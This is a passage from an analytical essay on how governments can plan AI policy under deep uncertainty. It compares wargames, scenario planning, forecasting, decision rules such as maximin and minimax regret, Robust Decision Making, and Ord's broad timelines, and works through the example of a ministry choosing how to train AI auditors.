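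The choice of participants is another weakness. RAND recruits people who work on AI policy or have shown an interest in it. Only 17 of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and in one of the four runs, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Their recommendations may differ a good deal from those of a real Principals Committee.

Nobody in these exercises plays China, the AI company or the AI agents, either. Research on role-play suggests this matters. Kesten Green (2005) gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts and asked them to predict what the parties had decided. Groups that acted out the conflict, with someone playing each side, were right about twice as often as people who only thought about it. RAND's participants all play the same side, so they probably miss much of this benefit.

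Researchers can run a crisis game as an experiment. Starting in 2018, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran one with hundreds of players. They gave only some groups a cyberweapon that could disable an enemy's nuclear command system, so they could see what difference it made. RAND is considering letting participants in future runs of Robot Insurgency trace the attack quickly. If it gave this ability to randomly chosen groups and kept everything else the same, it could test whether attribution changes the advice. So far it has adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, which makes comparisons harder.

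### Experiments with a control group

The controlled studies of scenario planning are fewer and smaller, and none are about AI. They measure its effects on how uncertain people feel, what they choose, and how well they forecast.

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range is usually too narrow. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reports experiments in which business students estimated uncertain quantities, and their ranges became wider after they had worked with several scenarios. This is an improvement if the original ranges were too narrow. But a wider range is also less useful for planning, and nobody can tell from its width alone whether it is now about right or too wide.

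In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved the quality of decisions compared with more traditional planning tools. Framing bias is the common tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a loss rather than a gain. For example, an official may like a programme described as inspecting 60% of hospitals but dislike the same programme described as leaving out 40%. The students were working on a classroom case, so they didn't have to defend a budget or persuade a minister.

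Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which transport experts judged long-range investments in freight infrastructure before and after considering them in scenarios. Unlike Schoemaker's students, the experts became neither more nor less confident overall. They judged an investment more favourably if it had done well in the scenario they considered, and less favourably if it had done badly. After considering several scenarios, they also tended to favour more flexible investments.

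If experienced professionals adjust their opinion of an investment to fit the future they have just read about, whoever selects the scenarios has considerable influence over the decision. The UK health department may therefore have made its officials more favourable to investment in AI by dropping the two slow-progress scenarios, even if nobody intended it.

Min Gong and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts as aids to planning under deep uncertainty. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals and many unknowns. They all used software to explore a large set of options, but one group saw scenarios of the future and the other saw forecasts. Although both groups explored the options in much the same way, the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose a robust plan, meaning one that did acceptably well across the full range of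 futures. This was apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst cases.

This is encouraging, but one of the researchers, Robert Lempert, had helped develop the methods that favour robust plans, so a replication by an unconnected team would be useful. Attention to worst cases also has a drawback, because a robust plan usually yields less in a future that turns out well than a plan designed for that future.

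Scenarios can also make decisions worse. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal (2019) found that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could harm both their demand forecasts and their decisions about how much to produce. These were routine business forecasts, where past sales are a fairly good guide. Scenarios may be more useful when the past is a poor guide, as it is with AI, but that is a guess no experiment has yet tested.

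### Why vivid futures add up to more than 100%

Philip Tetlock found the most troubling effect while studying political forecasters. Suppose, for example, that the ministry asks an official how AI will have developed by the end of 2031, when its first auditors start work. She assigns probabilities to three possible outcomes, and they add up to 100%. She then attends a workshop that describes several ways each outcome could happen, and she gives a probability for each of those ways.

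| Outcome by the end of 2031 | Before the workshop | After the workshop, route by route |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms human experts at nearly everything | 20% | An American company automates its research: 15%. A Chinese company does so: 10%. Researchers publish a much cheaper method: 10%. **Total 35%** |
| AI keeps improving, but people still do most expert work | 50% | Strict rules slow its adoption: 25%. Firms are slow to reorganise: 30%. **Total 55%** |
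| AI progress nearly stops | 30% | Investors withdraw: 20%. A war cuts off the supply of chips: 15%. The public turns against AI: 10%. **Total 45%** |
| Sum | 100% | 135% |

Each estimate in the last column looks reasonable on its own, but the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100% if exactly one outcome must happen and each can happen in only one of the ways listed. The official has only pictured the possibilities in more detail, without learning any new facts about AI.

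Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained that people judge how likely something is by the reasons that come to mind, and a more specific description brings more of them to mind. In one of their studies, students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of American deaths. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%.

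The ministry could scale the official's new numbers down so that they add up to 100% again. Her probability for the first outcome would then have risen from 20% before the workshop to 26%, and her probability for the middle outcome would have fallen from 50% to 41%. Scaling therefore corrects the total but leaves a bias towards the outcomes the workshop described in most detail. An organiser who wrote three stories about fast progress and one about slow progress could shift the result towards fast progress without arguing for it.

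In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes scenario exercises in which specialists and other well-informed people considered the futures of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and Japan. After imagining detailed scenarios, they gave probabilities that added up to well over one. The effect was strongest among "foxes", who draw on many different ideas and had been better forecasters in the rest of his research. "Hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, were less affected, perhaps because they dismissed any scenario that did not fit the idea. Imagining many kinds of upheaval also made the foxes' forecasts less accurate, because upheaval is rare (Quebec, for instance, did not secede).

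The direction of the error is harder to predict for AI, because no outcome is as obviously the status quo as Canada staying together. Progress has been fast for several years, so a sudden stop and a sudden acceleration would both be changes. A workshop could exaggerate the likelihood of either, depending on which scenarios the organisers present.

Tetlock's result and Gong's are compatible. A vivid disaster scenario makes people take the worst case seriously when they choose a plan, but it also makes them think the disaster is more likely. A planner can keep the first effect and limit the second by collecting participants' probability estimates before the workshop and using the workshop only to find where a plan fails.

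### Tying scenarios to questions with answers

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners can think about distant futures but seldom find out whether they were right. Forecasters regularly do, but only on questions that can be settled fairly soon. In the combined method, a team writes several scenarios, works out which early events would make each one more or less likely, and asks skilled forecasters for the probability of those events. As the answers come in, the team learns which scenario the world seems to be moving towards.

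Suppose the ministry gives a 20% chance to a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts by 2029. It asks forecasters whether any leading AI company will announce before the end of 2027 that AI does most of its research without supervision. They put the chance at 60% if the world is heading for that scenario and at 20% if it is not. If the announcement comes, the probability of the scenario rises to 43%, which is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16). If the date passes without an announcement, the probability falls to 11%.

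A question is useful only if its answer is more likely in one scenario than in another. "Will AI companies spend more next year?" is easy to settle, but the ministry would learn very little from the answer if spending would probably rise in both scenarios.

This method is especially useful when the parties to a decision cannot agree on probabilities. An official who gives the scenario only a 5% chance and a colleague who gives it 50% may still agree that the announcement is three times as likely if the scenario is coming true as if it is not. If so, they also agree on how far each should revise their estimate after an announcement, the official from 5% to 14% and the colleague from 50% to 75%.

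The link between the short-run question and the distant scenario is the weak point. Tetlock's best-known forecasting tournaments showed that some people are consistently good at questions that can be settled within about a year, but not that anyone can tell which of these questions are good signs of what will happen in ten years. Companies may also keep the most informative events secret, as the cuts to METR's report on Anthropic suggest, and the ministry could then mistake a lack of news for slow progress.

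### Writing the policy into the story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project starts with the plan rather than a set of futures. It challenges anyone with a proposal for advanced AI to write a plausible story, even one page long, in which the proposal makes the world better. A proposal that fails this test has a serious problem, but it may still be a bad idea even if it passes.

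The AI Futures Project gives several examples of what such a story can expose. One is the proposal to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments did after earlier waves of automation. The writer has to decide which jobs these workers move into, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it will be before AI can do them too. Another is the aim of beating China to AGI. The writer has to continue the story after the United States gets there first, and say what it does with a lead of perhaps a year while China rushes to catch up.

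A third example is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose a company suspects that its best system has dangerous goals, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to determine what the company does next. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law could still be valuable if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, since courts would still be able to enforce it. In that case, the two sides have at least learned that they expect different futures.

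The most useful question in the method is whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. The ministry's auditors, for example, might prefer to work for AI companies, which would want to hire the best graduates and could pay far more than a regulator. The ministry would therefore need to address pay or limit how soon auditors may join companies they have inspected. Critics can reply that leaders often act out of pride or impulse rather than interest. The AI Futures Project allows for this, but asks the author to explain why a character would miss an obvious opportunity.

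The method suits ambitious plans better than modest ones, because a small measure rarely changes how a scenario ends. For a small measure, the AI Futures Project suggests finding a scenario in which it does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how contrived its events are.

The main danger of scenario planning is that adding detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less probable. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul to estimate probabilities for the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although a break for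 any reason must be at least as likely as a break that follows an invasion.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points and favouring policies that work in many of them. This keeps planners from relying on one scenario, but the unpacking effect returns if readers then give each scenario a probability. The ministry should therefore ask officials for their estimates before giving them the scenarios.

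## Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

Suppose the ministry asks its officials how likely transformative AI is before 2030, and their answers range from 5% to 50%. The ministry still has to choose a plan for auditing AI. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty, which can lead to different plans even when everyone agrees on what each plan would achieve in each future.

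The ministry is considering three plans. Under the insurance plan, it retrains a full staff of experienced engineers as auditors now and keeps them on whatever happens. Under the staged plan, it trains a small team now and enlarges it as AI improves. Under the waiting plan, it spends the money on other services until the effects of AI are obvious. Transformative AI may arrive early (before 2030), in the middle period (2030 to 2040) or late (after 2040). The payoffs below are invented and represent each plan's benefit to the country after costs.

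| Plan | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Staged | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Waiting | −4 | 5 | 12 |

Waiting works badly if AI arrives early, because nobody is ready to inspect it. Waiting works best if AI arrives late, because the ministry can put the money to good use elsewhere for years and then train auditors for the systems that exist at that point.

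The first step is to discard any "dominated" option, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one future. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that nearly all researchers would do this. For example, a more expensive version of the insurance plan with outcomes of 3, 4 and 4 would be discarded. None of the three plans in the table is dominated, since each is the best in one future. According to Dominitz and Manski, there are reasonable ways to choose among the options that remain, but no single best way.

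### Four rules

In the formulas below, *a* is a plan, *s* is a future, and *u(a, s)* is the payoff of that plan in that future.

Someone who trusts a set of probabilities can choose the plan with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by the probability *p(s)* of each future:

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

If early arrival has a probability of 10%, middle arrival 20% and late arrival 70%, waiting is worth 0.1 × (−4) + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.0. The staged plan is worth 7.1 and insurance 4, so the ministry should wait.

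The maximin rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, needs no probabilities. The planner looks up the worst payoff of each plan and chooses the plan whose worst payoff is highest:

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s)$$

The worst payoffs are 4 for insurance, 3 for the staged plan and −4 for waiting, so the ministry buys insurance. Insurance yields one unit more than the staged plan if AI arrives early, but two less if AI arrives in the middle period and four less if it arrives late.

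Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing plans by regret, the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have yielded. Under his minimax regret rule, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s \left[\max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s)\right]$$

The best possible payoffs in the three futures are 4, 6 and 12. Subtracting each plan's payoffs from these gives the regrets:

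| Plan | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Staged | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The ministry now chooses the staged plan. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that this rule, which people sometimes confuse with maximin, leads to the same choice as maximin only in special cases. A planner using maximin ignores the eight units that insurance wastes if AI arrives late, because insurance's payoff of 4 in that scenario is no worse than its payoff in any other.

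Minimax regret can also favour bold action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies by their regret under many assumptions about the climate and the economy, to find the one with the smallest maximum regret across 100 values. Guarding against errors in the models meant cutting emissions faster.

With the fourth rule, the planner fixes a minimum acceptable payoff, *c*, and chooses the plan that reaches it in the largest number of futures:

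$$\max_a \#\{s : u(a,s) \ge c\}$$

The choice of plan depends on the minimum. If it is 4, the ministry buys insurance, which reaches 4 in all three futures, while the other plans do so in two. If it is 6, the staged plan is best because it reaches 6 in two futures. If it is 9, only waiting reaches it in any future. Officials should therefore agree on the minimum before they see the table, or they may set it to suit the plan they already prefer. Analysts can apply the same rule to regret. If the ministry accepts a regret of up to 4, the staged plan stays within that limit in all three futures and each of the others in only two.

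### Arguing about a threshold instead of a date

A ministry whose officials disagree about the probabilities can still use expected value by working backwards to find what someone would have to believe for waiting to be the right choice.

Suppose everyone accepts a 20% chance of middle arrival. Call the probability of early arrival *p*, which leaves 0.8 − *p* for late arrival. The expected value of waiting is then 10.6 − 16*p*, and that of the staged plan is 7.6 − 5*p*. Waiting beats the staged plan only when *p* is below 3/11, or about 27%, and insurance beats it only when *p* is above 72%.

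The officials need to settle only whether early arrival is more or less likely than 27%, which is a much narrower question than when AI will arrive. Two officials who put the probability at 5% and 25% have very different views of AI, but both should vote to wait, while two who put it at 35% and 65% should both vote for the staged plan. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who accepts that range can reject waiting without choosing a figure within it.

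The threshold depends on the other numbers. If middle arrival has a probability of 40% rather than 20%, the threshold falls to 18%. It also falls to about 18% if the country would lose 10 units instead of 4 by being unprepared for early arrival. Two officials with the same timeline may therefore favour different plans, because the one who favours the staged plan expects more damage from unaudited AI than the one who favours waiting. They would discover this by comparing payoffs, but would miss it if they only argued about forecasts.

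Sarma and colleagues make a common argument for caution, suggesting that planning for harder scenarios often yields tools that also work well in easier ones. In the table, insurance works in every future, but if AI arrives late it yields only a third of what waiting would have. Whether preparing for the worst is worthwhile in milder futures depends on its cost, which planners have to estimate.

### How Robust Decision Making works

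A real ministry must consider far more than three futures. Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method developed at RAND for comparing plans across hundreds or thousands of them. It grew out of an argument about military simulations. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, a British task force took about two months to reach them. RAND researchers who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to use the time to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. RDM's developers later argued that the sceptics should have asked instead whether the models could help Britain decide what forces to send.

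In an RDM study, the people who have to make or live with the decision first list their goals, their options, and the factors they cannot control. Analysts then build a computer model that connects these. For the auditors, the uncontrollable factors might include the arrival date, the share of dangerous faults that a trained auditor can find, the salaries that AI companies offer, and whether foreign companies let British auditors see their models.

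Next, the analysts test every plan in every future. Each future is a combination of values, such as AI arriving in 2029, auditors finding half the faults, and companies refusing access. The analysts try to cover a wide range of combinations, including those that match the beliefs of each party in the dispute. Detailed models can be too slow for this. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025), a study of electricity policy in India, describes a faster method. The researchers ran a detailed model a limited number of times, trained fast statistical approximations of it on the results, and used these to test policy packages in thousands of possible contexts.

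The analysts then look for the conditions in which a plan fails. Suppose they count a regret above 4 as failure, and the staged plan fails in 2,000 of 10,000 futures. A search algorithm looks for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. It might find that 1,600 of the failures, but only 200 of the successes, are futures in which AI arrives before 2029 and companies refuse access. The stress test has then given the ministry a scenario that exposes the plan's weakness, without anyone having to guess beforehand which futures will matter, as they must when building scenarios by hand.

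The ministry could address this weakness by revising the plan to negotiate access now, while companies still want its goodwill. The analysts would then run the revised plan through the same futures and search for new ways it might fail.

Finally, everyone compares the trade-offs. Suppose the access agreement has a drawback worth half a unit in every future, but a benefit worth five units in those where AI arrives before 2029 and companies would otherwise have refused access. The agreement is worth having if such futures have a combined probability above 10%. People still have to consider probabilities at this point, but only for one specific danger. The computer does not choose the plan. If officials find that they left out an option or an objective, they return to the beginning.

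### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

An early application to climate policy shows the whole process. In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments trying to cut greenhouse gas emissions should rely on a carbon tax alone or also subsidise low-carbon technology. Many economists favour the tax, and subsidies for new technology have a mixed record. But a tax alone might not be enough if firms hesitate to adopt technology that nobody they know has tried.

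Robalino and Lempert compared four strategies: doing nothing, a tax alone, subsidies alone, and both together. In their model, simulated firms chose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The firms had imperfect information and learned from others that had already switched. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each technology, how cautious the firms were, and how much damage climate change would do.

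The researchers kept only futures in which the model reproduced the previous 50 years of economic growth and energy use. They also ruled out any technology spreading faster than the fastest on record. From the many futures that remained, a search algorithm selected 1,611 that differed as much as possible. Their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century still differed by up to a factor of ten, so fitting the model to history had done little to narrow the range.

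Doing nothing and using subsidies alone both gave consistently worse results, which left a choice between the tax alone and the tax with subsidies. Robalino and Lempert identified the five inputs most closely linked to emissions. Four concerned how easily new technology spreads: how fast its cost falls as more firms adopt it, how quickly firms learn from one another, how much they dislike risk, and how their preferences differ. The fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone did best when technology spread easily and the damage was small. Adding subsidies in those futures wasted only a little money, while omitting them in other futures was expensive.

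The researchers then drew a chart with the probability that technology would spread with difficulty on one axis and the probability of serious climate damage on the other. A line separated the beliefs that favoured the tax alone from those that favoured the combination, and the combination covered the larger area. Readers who disagreed about both probabilities could find their positions on the chart and see whether their beliefs favoured the same policy. Even fairly modest worries about either problem were reason to prefer the combination.

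This part of the analysis had examined only six of the 30 inputs. To check its conclusion, Robalino and Lempert had the computer search the others for a plausible future in which the conclusion was wrong. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. That is more thorough than most policy analysis. But the search covered only futures the model could produce, so it would not have caught an error in the model's basic account of how firms behave.

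RDM has since helped people with opposing interests plan together. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water supplies in the American West, used it with the states that share the Colorado River. The states could agree on where their water supply was vulnerable without agreeing on a rainfall forecast. Analysts worked out the best set of measures for each of many futures, then counted how often each measure appeared in those sets. Measures that appeared in most of them could start first, and the rest could wait until it was clearer which future was coming.

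### How far this has gone for AI

Nobody appears to have completed a comparable RDM study of when AI will arrive or how to govern it. Researchers have proposed such work, and some have built models that do part of it.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends RDM for the policies in which AI companies set out the tests and safeguards they will apply to their most powerful models. He argues that these policies deal mainly with preventing disasters and include too little about what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, where AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their intended responses. Officials who may never agree on the probability of a disaster can still state what they would do if it happened, and find out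 whether their responses would conflict. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because firm promises would reduce their freedom to react to competitors.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the same reasoning without the computation in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as it can. Their strategy is not meant to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. Like the staged plan, it would seldom be the best strategy in hindsight, but it should rarely be a terrible one.

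In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) models a question close to the ministry's, namely how much a society should spend each year to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Under most of the assumptions he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified, even if the people paying care nothing about future generations. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, how soon it might materialise and how well the spending would work. The best level of spending was slightly more than 8% of GDP, according to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches.

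Jones ran ten million simulations, as an RDM analyst might, but he used them to calculate an average, which requires probabilities. He assumed that every extinction risk between 0 and 2% was equally likely, and that spending was equally likely to remove any share of that risk, from none to all of it. A sceptic who thinks the risk is at most 0.1% has no reason to accept the 8% average. An RDM analyst could use the same simulations to test a plan to spend 1% of GDP a year and look for the conditions in which the money is wasted.

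In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile when its effectiveness, multiplied by the amount people would pay to remove the risk, is greater than 1. In his standard case this product is 3. If the risk were five times smaller, or the spending five times less effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. So the sceptic and the advocate could debate whether the standard case overstates this product by more than a factor of three, rather than debate the average.

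Other models cover smaller parts of the problem. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) studies taxes and limits on low-quality AI-generated content. It considers a set of probability distributions and seeks the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable one. This leads to higher taxes and stricter limits than a planner would choose with a single trusted distribution. *Risk-Averse Power System Resilience Planning Under AI Data Center Demand Growth* (2026) applies similar mathematics to electricity grids, giving extra weight to the average outcome in the worst cases. It addresses sudden changes in demand, such as a load that fell from about 450 megawatts to 40 within seconds. Neither model shows how a government should prepare for advanced AI when its arrival date is unknown. Even for data centres, *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power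 Systems* (2026) still describes simulations that combine the physical grid with the behaviour of institutions as "a promising approach" to deep uncertainty.

One obstacle is the lack of a model that people trust. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that failed to reproduce 50 years of data on energy and growth. No such record exists for AI that automates its own research, or for how governments respond to it. Building a detailed model also takes money and time, and AI could change considerably before the model was finished.

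Supporters of RDM can answer that the method is meant for exactly these conditions. A small model could include rival theories of how much AI speeds up research without analysts having to choose between them. If the ministry's plan failed under only one theory, officials would know which research to follow. If it failed under all of them, they could drop the plan without waiting for the researchers to agree. That seems reason enough to try a modest version, provided nobody presents the share of futures in which a plan succeeds as its probability of success.

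### Whether to use probabilities at all

Some advocates of planning under deep uncertainty would do without probabilities. According to *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, practitioners tend to see estimating them as an unnecessary step that adds complexity and contributes little to the decision. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, another online post, goes further, claiming that deep uncertainty makes expected-utility reasoning "virtually useless". (Expected utility is expected value with payoffs measured by how much they matter to the person choosing.) The post's author agreed in the comments that a weaker claim would be easier to accept.

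The stronger claim is hard to defend. An official who is confident only that the probability of early arrival is below 15% already knows enough to prefer waiting to the staged plan in the example. Ignoring that bound would make her decision worse.

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person should express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, can show where planners who state no probabilities rely on implicit ones. Suppose an analyst generates futures by spacing AI's arrival dates evenly over the 30 years from 2027 to 2056. AI will arrive before 2030 in one tenth of those futures. If officials prefer the plan that succeeds in the most futures, they are in effect giving arrival before 2030 a 10% chance, though nobody has argued for that number. If the analyst's range ended in 2041 instead, the implicit chance would be 20%.

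The choice of decision rule can hide a belief in the same way. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people do under the present policy but knows only a range for how well they would do under a proposed one. Under minimax regret, the planner makes the same choice as a Bayesian who expects the result to fall in the middle of the range. Under maximin, the planner always keeps the present policy, whatever the evidence shows, because the bottom of the range is always below what people already have.

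A single extreme scenario can also determine which plan a worst-case rule selects. Suppose someone on the ministry's staff imagines a future in which spies steal a dangerous model from the auditors' offices, with payoffs of −10 for insurance, −6 for the staged plan and 0 for waiting. The worst payoff for waiting in any future is still −4, which is now the highest of the three plans' worst payoffs, so a planner using maximin would switch from insurance to waiting. Because maximin ignores probabilities, anyone can change the selected plan by imagining a bad enough outcome for it, whether the chance of that outcome is one in ten or one in a million.

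People already cite the worst case to argue for regulating AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators should act against the worst outcomes when nobody can assign probabilities to them. On this view, the possibility of human extinction justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence. The argument is persuasive if the losses from regulation are small compared with the catastrophe and regulation creates no comparable danger of its own. But an opponent can describe a catastrophe that regulation would cause, such as a hostile state getting ahead in AI, and regulators can't use the principle to choose between the two risks without some idea of how likely each is.

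Minimax regret has a different fault, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option that the rule itself rejects can change the choice between the others, so an adviser could manipulate the decision by proposing such an option. Suppose a consultant offers the ministry a crash programme that would pay 12 if AI arrived early and −2 otherwise. The best possible payoff for early arrival rises from 4 to 12, so the regret of the staged plan in that future rises from 1 to 9. The largest regret for insurance is still 8, and the largest for the crash programme is 14. The ministry would therefore reject the crash programme but switch from the staged plan to insurance.

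Defenders of the alternative methods can concede most of these points, since RDM analysts often count how many futures give acceptable results rather than relying on the single worst one. Their best reply is that a Bayesian account describes how one person should act on her beliefs, but the ministry has many officials and answers to a parliament and a public with beliefs of their own.

Suppose one official puts early arrival at 10% and another puts it at 50%, and both put middle arrival at 20%. Averaging their estimates of early arrival gives 30%, which is above the 27% threshold and favours the staged plan. If the first official has the better forecasting record and gets 60% of the weight, the average is 26%, and the ministry should wait. The officials are then arguing about whose opinion counts for more instead of about AI, and the loser has no reason to accept the result. Opponents of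 a plan can also attack the forecast behind it without discussing whether the plan would work just as well under their own.

Even a single decision-maker may have little credible basis for choosing a probability. Dominitz and Manski use the term "incredible certitude" for conclusions that rest on strong assumptions with little support. They apply it to statisticians who fill gaps in survey data by placing a subjective probability distribution over possible explanations, with little credible basis for the distribution they choose. The same criticism applies to an official who enters 27% because a spreadsheet has to be filled in. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article on the British Society for the Philosophy of Science website, similarly argues that standard models of rational choice start to give unreliable or unhelpful advice under deep uncertainty. Its example is the plan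 to protect London and the Thames Estuary from flooding up to 2100.

A Bayesian can answer that a poor published estimate is still better than a hidden one, because other people can criticise it. That is a good reason to publish the estimates, but it does not show that the ministry must combine them into one number before acting.

The officials could compromise on a range of probabilities. Suppose they can agree only that early arrival has a probability between 10% and 40%, and that middle arrival has 20%. They can then calculate each plan's expected value at the least favourable point in the range. For both waiting and the staged plan, that point is 40%, where waiting is worth 4.2 and the staged plan 5.6. Insurance is worth 4 throughout the range, so the staged plan is best on this test. If they could agree on a maximum of 25%, waiting would be best, at 6.6 against 6.35 for the staged plan.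 The far-fetched theft would hardly affect either result if everyone agreed that it was very unlikely. The officials still have to defend the ends of the range, and someone who expects early arrival will push for a higher maximum, but a range is easier to negotiate than a single figure.

It makes sense for the ministry to calculate thresholds first and see whether the officials' estimates all fall on the same side. If they do, expected value is enough to choose a plan. If they don't, the staged plan is a reasonable choice, because its largest regret is half that of the others. The officials should also check that this advantage holds when they change the payoffs and the list of options.

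None of these methods deals well with a future that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski note that a decision-maker has to specify the possible states of the world in advance, so decision theory is about "known unknowns". *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with the most advanced AI, people cannot conceive of all the events that matter. This is as much a problem for a Bayesian, who has to divide 100% probability among listed possibilities, as for an RDM analyst, whose computer can search only the futures in its model. The staged plan gives some protection because the ministry keeps back some of its money at the start and can spend it later on something that was not in the table.

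## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

The staged plan leaves open how the ministry should divide its effort between work that will be ready within a year or two and work that needs a decade. Charitable funders and researchers face the same choice and have done most of the thinking about it.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that planners should take the whole range of credible dates for transformative AI seriously instead of picking an early or a late one. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% probability to arrival between three and 100 years from now.

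### Why a single year misleads

Ord gives two reasons for such a wide distribution. The first is that well-informed people have long disagreed and still do. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to believe that experts whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be right, even though many of them come from other fields and know things that no one person is well placed to judge.

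Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil are less certain about AI timelines than their reputations suggest. In 2023, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

Many people associate Kokotajlo with 2027 because of the scenario he co-wrote. By March 2026, his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this distribution by US presidential term:

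| Term in which the AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord adds that if Kokotajlo summed up his forecast as "four years", nearly everyone would take him to mean between three and five. If those years then passed without incident, people might consider him, and others who worry about AI, discredited.

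Ord also expects some ministers to treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

### What a slow project is worth

Suppose a project has a payoff *B* if it matures before transformative AI arrives and is worth nothing otherwise. If *L* is its lead time and *T* is the time until AI arrives, its expected value is

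$$V = B \times P(T > L)$$

Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. The book is therefore the better choice if its payoff would be more than 1.25 times that of a project certain to finish in time. People's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

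The discount depends heavily on whose forecast the author uses. If the author uses Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 will probably come too late, so it would need more than twice the payoff of the quick project to be worth choosing.

The formula is also crude, because it counts a book that becomes influential a month before AI arrives as a complete success. The ministry's auditors would do some good each year, so most of the benefit would be lost if AI arrived a year after the first class graduated. But governments will still have important decisions to make after AI arrives, and trained auditors might help with those. A planner can allow for both possibilities by estimating the payoff for each arrival date and calculating the expected value.

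Ord's examples of slow projects come from his own career. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance". Ord did not know what Dafoe meant by the term, but the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI might be too close. He chose these examples with hindsight, knowing they had done very well. Many new organisations fail and most books change very little, so a funder estimating *B* for a new project should include the failures.

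### How much to hedge
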